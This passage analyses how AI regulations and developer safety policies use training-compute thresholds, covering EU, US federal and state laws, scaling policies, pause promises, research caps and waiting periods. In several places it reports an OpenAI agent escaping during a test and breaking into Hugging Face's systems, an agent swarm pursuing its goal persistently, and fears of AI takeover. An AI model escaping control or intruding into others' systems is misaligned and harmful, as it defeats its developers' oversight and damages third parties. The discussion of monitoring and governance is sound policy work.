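The American order of October 2023 required much less. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft of the model, who held the weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

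The order did not give the government power to reject a model based on a report. If a report included a bad test result, officials would have needed another law to act on it.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, probably the first released model to cross the order's main threshold, came out a month later, although developers would have had to report planned training before then. The order therefore provides almost no evidence on whether reporting at this level works.

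### California's veto and SB 53

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have been much stricter, and many of its duties would have applied before training. Before starting to train a model above the bill's thresholds, a developer would have had to be able to fully shut down both the training run and the finished model. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

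Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he objected to the threshold itself. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are reasonable criticisms of a rule that imposes heavy duties based on size, but they have less force when size only determines who must report.

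After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The result was SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. It has a revenue condition instead of SB 1047's condition on training cost. Its main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has passed 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

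*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, summarises what such companies must do. They must assess catastrophic risks and publish a framework that explains how they manage them. They must also publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

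Developers above 10^26 with less revenue have lighter duties, but must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, much less than the EU's maximum.

SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't let the state approve, delay or recall a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may fix the wrong practice in law, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. A disclosure law lets companies design their own precautions and produces evidence that the state can check and later use to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly calls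 mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this quickly.

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a weakness in this approach, since a disclosure law may not cover the events that matter. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's test for a mandatory report. Under that test, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but only in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company can therefore lose control of an agent that breaks into another company's computers and still plausibly argue that it did not have to report the incident to California.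 Much of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue condition.

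The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which, like the other two laws, covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers describe SB 53 as its inspiration.

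### Proposals to block a release

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more than transparency. Anthropic had supported all three state laws because it believed regulators did not yet know enough about the risks to write detailed rules. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this has changed, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how much damage a leading model could do to computer security. He draws a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to be tested before they can carry passengers.

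Under the proposal, which Anthropic released as draft legislation alongside the essay, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation under government inspection. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. If they showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block the model's release. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism, since an official who can block a product could use that power to help its competitors.

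Amodei's outline would use compute only to select models for testing, as Heim and Koessler recommended, but it doesn't specify the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would cover far fewer models than one of 10^25, so a qualified tester could spend much more time on each, but a dangerous model would be more likely to fall below it. Anthropic has an interest in the choice, because mandatory tests would be a smaller burden for a large company than for a new competitor that had just crossed the threshold.

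California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would revise SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, reports that it would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue condition, this spending condition would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell.

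AB 1 would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. The state would place independent evaluators inside large developers, where they could follow the work as it happens. Under SB 53, officials depend mainly on what companies write about themselves. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include loss of control of the kind seen in 2026.

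The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. A companion bill, SB 27, would let the office limit how much compute developers use for research.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override much of this. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, displace state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. As of early December 2026, no member had formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

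Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would also be at risk, though lawyers would probably argue about whether a duty to report an incident regulates "development". If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs at the end of the three-year period would use about 125 times as much as those at the start.

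The September 2026 White House accord between the federal government and developers consists of voluntary commitments, so crossing a compute threshold creates no legal duty under it.

### Before training, before release and after release

The table compares the main rules and proposals. "Operations" includes integer as well as floating-point arithmetic.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
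|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP as an indicator | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notice, evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports; possible restriction or recall | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
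| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Shutdown capability and safety protocol before training; no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; main duties also require revenue over $500 million | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
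| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, under a framework inspired by SB 53 | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| Anthropic's proposal | Models above a compute threshold | Third-party tests; government may block release | Proposal |
| California AB 1 | Above 10^25 operations; strongest duties also require over $100 million a year in research spending | Risk assessment before internal use and release, embedded evaluators, emergency orders | Bill introduced 7 December 2026 |

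Few of these rules apply before training. The EU can require notice at that stage, and Executive Order 14110 could require reports, but under either rule a developer could start training without waiting for an answer. SB 1047 would have set conditions for starting a run but would not have required the state's approval. Before training, regulators can ask about security and the developer's ability to shut the run down, but they have no trained model to test.

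Most of the safety work is due around release, when SB 53 requires a transparency report and signatories of the EU Code submit their risk reports. Anthropic's proposal would also apply then, but unlike the laws in force, it would let the government refuse the release. Incident reports and the EU's powers to withdraw or recall a model mostly apply after customers have begun using it.

Rules tied to release may not cover the period when a developer uses a capable model only internally. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, so a safety check at release would have come too late. SB 53 addresses internal use only through periodic summaries of risk. AB 1's assessment comes before internal use, so it could help earlier, but only if the developer could recognise the danger in its own tests.

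AB 1 is also the only rule in the table that would expressly let an authority suspend training. The state would have to issue an emergency order to stop a run, for example to contain a critical safety incident, as crossing 10^25 operations would not stop it automatically. To act in time, officials would need to learn of the danger during the run from the developer's own report, a whistleblower or an evaluator inside the company.

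## How developers tied their own safety tests to compute

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each planned to repeat their safety tests whenever their models' "effective compute" had grown by a set multiple, so that they could catch dangerous abilities before a training run ended. The multiple was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Each company measured it from the last model it had tested, so the trigger rose as its models grew, whereas a fixed legal threshold such as 10^26 catches more models every year. Even so, Anthropic had dropped its multiple by 2026, along with a promise to pause, and the other two companies had also moved to different triggers.

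### Estimating effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose a company develops a training method that needs a third as many operations as its old one to produce an equally good model. If the company also doubles the number of operations it uses for its next model, effective compute rises sixfold (2 × 3).

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without any improvements in technique. Hardware use doesn't measure this directly, so the company estimated it by tracking how capabilities grow with scale, for example through a model's loss on a test set. One way to do that is to train several models of different sizes with the old method, measure their loss on the same unseen text, and plot loss against compute. The company then measures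 the new model's loss on that text and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it.

Suppose a company's old training method reaches a loss of 2.00 with the last model's compute, 1.93 with twice as much and 1.83 with six times as much. The new model used twice as many operations as the last one and reached a loss of 1.83, rather than the roughly 1.93 expected from the old method. The company concludes that effective compute has risen sixfold and that the new method is three times as efficient. A rule to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute would therefore require testing this model, although the number of operations only doubled.

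Because the curve is so flat, a 1% error in the measured loss changes the estimate of effective compute by about 20% in this example. Loss on ordinary text also doesn't reflect much of what a model gains when developers teach it to use tools or to reason at length. Anthropic therefore also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Effective compute would be awkward to use in law. Each company measures it against its own earlier methods, so a sixfold rise at one company may not equal a sixfold rise at another. Those methods are usually trade secrets, so an outside inspector with records of chip use could check the number of operations but not the gain in efficiency.

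### The rules of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and credits the idea behind it to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model and its protections against misuse before releasing it.

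Anthropic would test for ASL-3 abilities each time effective compute increased fourfold, even in the middle of a training run.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a draft, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's promise to test all its frontier models, including at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. Google DeepMind had the longest interval in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, where it aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

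A hypothetical 96-day run illustrates how much these intervals differ. It accumulates effective compute at a steady rate and ends with 16 times as much as the last model tested.

| Company and date of rule | Interval between tests | Days on which compute triggers a test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | 12, 24, 48 and 96 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 24 and 96 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 36 |

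Even the strictest rule requires no test between the midpoint of the run and its last day, because the final doubling of compute takes half the run. Under Anthropic's rule, the gap between required tests is 72 days.

Tests in the middle of a run are also harder to interpret. A half-trained model has not yet been through the fine-tuning that would bring out its abilities, so it may look safer than the finished model will be. Anthropic promised to fine-tune models partway through a run before testing them, and hoped that a safety margin would account for any abilities the tests still missed.

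### The safety buffer

Anthropic designed its tests to flag a model before it became dangerous. It aimed for a safety buffer of six, meaning that a model that only just got flagged would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests, because a model can fall just short of the alarm at one test and then grow by a full interval before the next. If developers test at every fourfold increase in compute, a model's compute could be almost four times the alarm point by the next test.

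Suppose safety tests can detect warning signs in a model from 100 units of effective compute, and the model becomes dangerous at 600. Testers examine it at 99 units and find nothing. Training continues, and 60 days later they test it again at 396 units and find the warning signs. At the same rate of training, the model would take another 41 days to reach 600, which gives the testers time to finish their work while training continues. Anthropic made the buffer between warning signs and danger larger than the interval between tests to allow for this time.

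Suppose instead that the tests are less sensitive than the company believes and that danger begins at 300 units. The model again passes at 99. It becomes dangerous after about 41 days, and nobody finds out until the next test 19 days later, even though the company has followed its own rule.

With a buffer of three and an interval of four, the company could still catch the model in time by luck, for example if it happened to test at 60 units and again at 240. If the tests are equally likely to fall at any point in the cycle, measured on a logarithmic scale, the first test past the alarm point comes too late about 21% of the time.

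The buffer can also fail if testers do not bring out a model's full abilities. In the first case, the model was at 396 units when the alarm went off. If someone stole it and found better prompts and tools that doubled its effective compute, it would perform like a model at 792, well past the danger point. Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if extra post-training could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its total training cost.

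A company can choose how often to test, but the size of the buffer depends on how quickly a dangerous ability develops after the first warning signs, which no one can measure until a model has become dangerous. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training despite these precautions, Anthropic's policy was to lock down its weights immediately and decide whether to delete them.

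### From multiples to judgement

Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer after 13 months. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The company says it dropped the buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough for it to determine how large the buffer should be.

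In the 2024 version, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each dangerous capability. This seems a sensible response to the problem with the buffer, since a fixed test can miss a danger its designers didn't foresee. But it relies more on the judgement of the people making the case.

Anthropic dropped the fourfold interval in the third version of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Under this version, no increase in compute, effective or otherwise, triggers a test. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it decides that a model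 used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

These duties apply to models in use, whereas the old rule could require a test halfway through a training run. Anthropic may well still test during training, but its policy no longer sets a schedule for those tests.

Effective compute now serves only to describe the pace of progress. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research by doubling the rate of progress. In the company's hypothetical example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold over a given period, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in the same period, because two ninefold increases multiply.

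Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version, gives no separate reason for dropping the fourfold interval and concentrates on problems with the capability thresholds that the tests were meant to detect. The company had expected a model to be clearly above or below a threshold, but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. By early 2026, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the trial's results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

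More frequent tests would not have solved this problem. A compute interval is much less useful when tests take longer to give a clear answer than the time between models. The shift towards post-training probably also made the interval less useful, since loss captures those gains poorly.

OpenAI moved away from compute earlier. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing when a new or changed deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. It sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of risk it tracks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision likewise replaced the sixfold compute interval with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

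A company that relies on judgement may underestimate its own model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger based on compute would not have depended on that estimate.

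But the old compute rules would probably not have prevented the break-in, because they required only tests, and the model escaped during a test. A compute trigger would have helped if it had switched on monitoring. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. The new system samples every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more compute. However, OpenAI still uses a model's capability to decide whether the requirement applies.

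### Promises to pause

Compute alone did not stop a training run under any of these policies. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a fourfold rise in compute triggered a test. If the test showed warning signs and the stronger security measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If the measures were not ready, it would pause training and study the risk. It could resume after designing new tests if the original test proved far too cautious. Otherwise, it would wait until the measures were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

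From the start, the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the 2024 version made this exception much broader. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, and repeated that description in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

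Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says it could do so at reasonable cost, so reaching that level did not force it to pause. The higher levels looked much harder to meet. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A company that kept its promise might therefore have had to pause for years.

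In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They accept that a pause by one developer alone could be self-defeating. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and would rather it were honest about that.

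But a public promise can be useful even if the company might break it. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, the promise meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A real pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a published report is likely to. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own.

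Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, which is arguably when a pause would do the most good and put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to it.

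OpenAI has retained a conditional promise to halt development. Under its 2023 draft, it would not further develop any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, it must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In a statement on that version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

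The promise became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra, including about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold, Constantin reports. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. This is fairly close to what the framework promised, although OpenAI had announced in the meantime that it was rewriting the framework.

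Three months later, Anthropic delayed a model without any trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

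## Compute limits meant to pause or slow development

Anthropic made the decision to delay in November on its own and can end the delay without anyone else's agreement. Several proposals would instead let governments impose delays by limiting compute. A government could ban training runs above a certain size, cap the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research, or require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Supporters of the milder limits call their approach "pacing", meaning deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability.

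### A ceiling on training runs

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join, under pressure if necessary.

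Under this treaty, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval, and the treaty's authorities would monitor the run. The treaty would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. It would also limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements. Without the post-training limit, a developer could take the published weights of a large existing model and keep improving them with runs that stayed under 10^24 FLOP.

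These limits are so low that Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough for a phone, would have needed approval, since it took about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 21 times the legal maximum. At the rental prices used earlier for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $2 million to $5 million, so the ban would also restrict developers much smaller than the largest companies. People could still use existing models.

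Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would also have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 35% of their peak speed, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in three weeks but would need almost six years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but could hardly do enough training to break the ban.

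Other proposals put the ceiling much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight, of which four give numbers:

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires approval, registration or monitoring above | Limits on chips or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; regulation above 10^17 |
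| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; regulation above 10^18 |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is twice the largest training run on public record, and if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will double in about five months. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a stricter limit than the number alone suggests, because it ‌adds the parent model's training compute to a distilled model's total, which the EU does not do.

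*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed proposed treaties and found that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. A ban at such a low threshold conflicts with Heim and Koessler's rule that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. Scher and colleagues know that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop many harmless models. They accept this because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and because they think setting the ceiling too high could lead to human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would have little reason to accept the same ceiling.

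### Lowering the ceiling

A fixed ceiling gets weaker every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. Their draft therefore allows the parties to change the thresholds during and after negotiations.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests a ceiling on training compute that a panel of experts would meet regularly to revise, using a broad set of capability tests. It gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling and 10^20 FLOP/s as a limit for a computing cluster. When a model reached an existing level of performance with less compute than before, the panel could lower the ceiling to match, with a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

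Suppose the best model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60 on these tests, and a year later another developer scores 60 with 4 × 10^24. The panel lowers the ceiling to 4 × 10^24. If methods keep improving at that rate, the ceiling falls to 1.6 × 10^24 after two years and to about 10^23 after five. A hundred H100s could complete a run of that size in about a month. By then the ceiling would apply to thousands of potential developers, and inspectors would have to look for small groups of chips instead of large data centres.

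Al Ramiah and colleagues would build some of the enforcement into hardware, such as chips that shut down when a cluster exceeds its limit, though they acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use. MIRI's draft prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient algorithms, so that the ceiling doesn't have to fall as fast. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers to expose violations. This ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since developing a new training method can take far less equipment than a large training run.

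### A cap on research compute

Under a research cap, a company could train a model of any size, as long as its work on making AI more capable stayed within a fixed share of its total compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on such research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. Most of the remaining compute goes to safety and to monitoring for misuse. The company keeps all its chips and can earn money from many of the ones it moves out of research.

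A cap on research compute covers experiments, training runs, the production of training data, and any AI agents that help with these tasks. It also covers work that improves both safety and capabilities. Final training runs use only a minority of research compute, so such a cap restricts much work that a ceiling on training runs would not.

How much a cap slows progress depends on how far research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model:

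rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, human or artificial, and K is research compute. If a cap cuts the share of compute used for research from 64% to 15%, K falls to 23% of its former level. With the same labour, progress slows to about 52% of its former speed. But AI agents also run on research compute. If agents did all the work and their number fell in proportion to K, progress would slow to 23% of its former speed. In this model, a cap therefore slows progress more as AI takes over more of the research.

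Tadepalli also uses the model to reinterpret an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. After Tadepalli accounts for growth in research compute, AI's share falls below half. If that is right, limits on research compute look more effective than METR's figure suggests.

A percentage cap does not stop research compute from growing. Suppose a cap cuts research from 64% of a company's compute to 15%. If the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute will return to the pre-cap level after about two years, though it will still be much lower than it would have been without the cap.

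Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that capabilities rise sharply. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

The estimate depends on the cap starting before AI has automated most research, and on companies obeying the broad definition of research instead of relabelling their work. Larsen and Dean would rely on audited disclosures to check compliance. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

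Their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, stated the assumptions behind a related calculation in *How to pace the US frontier*. The limits begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Companies must then give 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. For everything else, it uses the median assumptions of two of its own forecasters. The calculated delay is therefore only as reliable as these forecasters' assumptions about how AI research will speed up, and such a speedup has no precedent.

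The AI Futures Project also points out that a constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, whereas extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can contribute more to safety research. At the extreme, a government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would amount to a pause on training. Even then, companies could stockpile data for later training runs.

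### Waiting periods and Amodei's essays

A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for research, regardless of the amount of compute. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and must wait 90 days before using each one in its own research. Its researchers are always one generation behind. If a better model arrives every month instead, they are three generations behind. The same 90-day wait therefore holds a company back more when AI is improving faster.

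Amodei is the best-known advocate of this idea, but came to support slowing down only in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei considers current models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong.

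Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had also pursued a goal with fanatical persistence. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

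The September essay proposes that companies first admit independent evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

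*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full the speed limit proposed in Amodei's November sequel. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Companies could still use older models for ordinary research tasks, such as writing code to filter data.

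This speed limit has no compute threshold. Someone has to judge whether a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. That judgment is harder to verify than an operation count, but developers can't evade it as easily by training a smaller model.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026) considers this almost absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Even if dangerously capable AI were six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total.

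Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, modelled several of these measures. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for comparison, but the estimates measure delays to different events.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
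| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two events |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Research cap of 15%, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The figures for the waiting periods are medians from wide ranges, and the one for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to an AI system. Still, putting off a large training run hardly matters in this model if Anthropic's researchers carry on with everything else, even though it sounds like the greater sacrifice of the two steps the company has taken.

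In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. They would use both if politics allowed.

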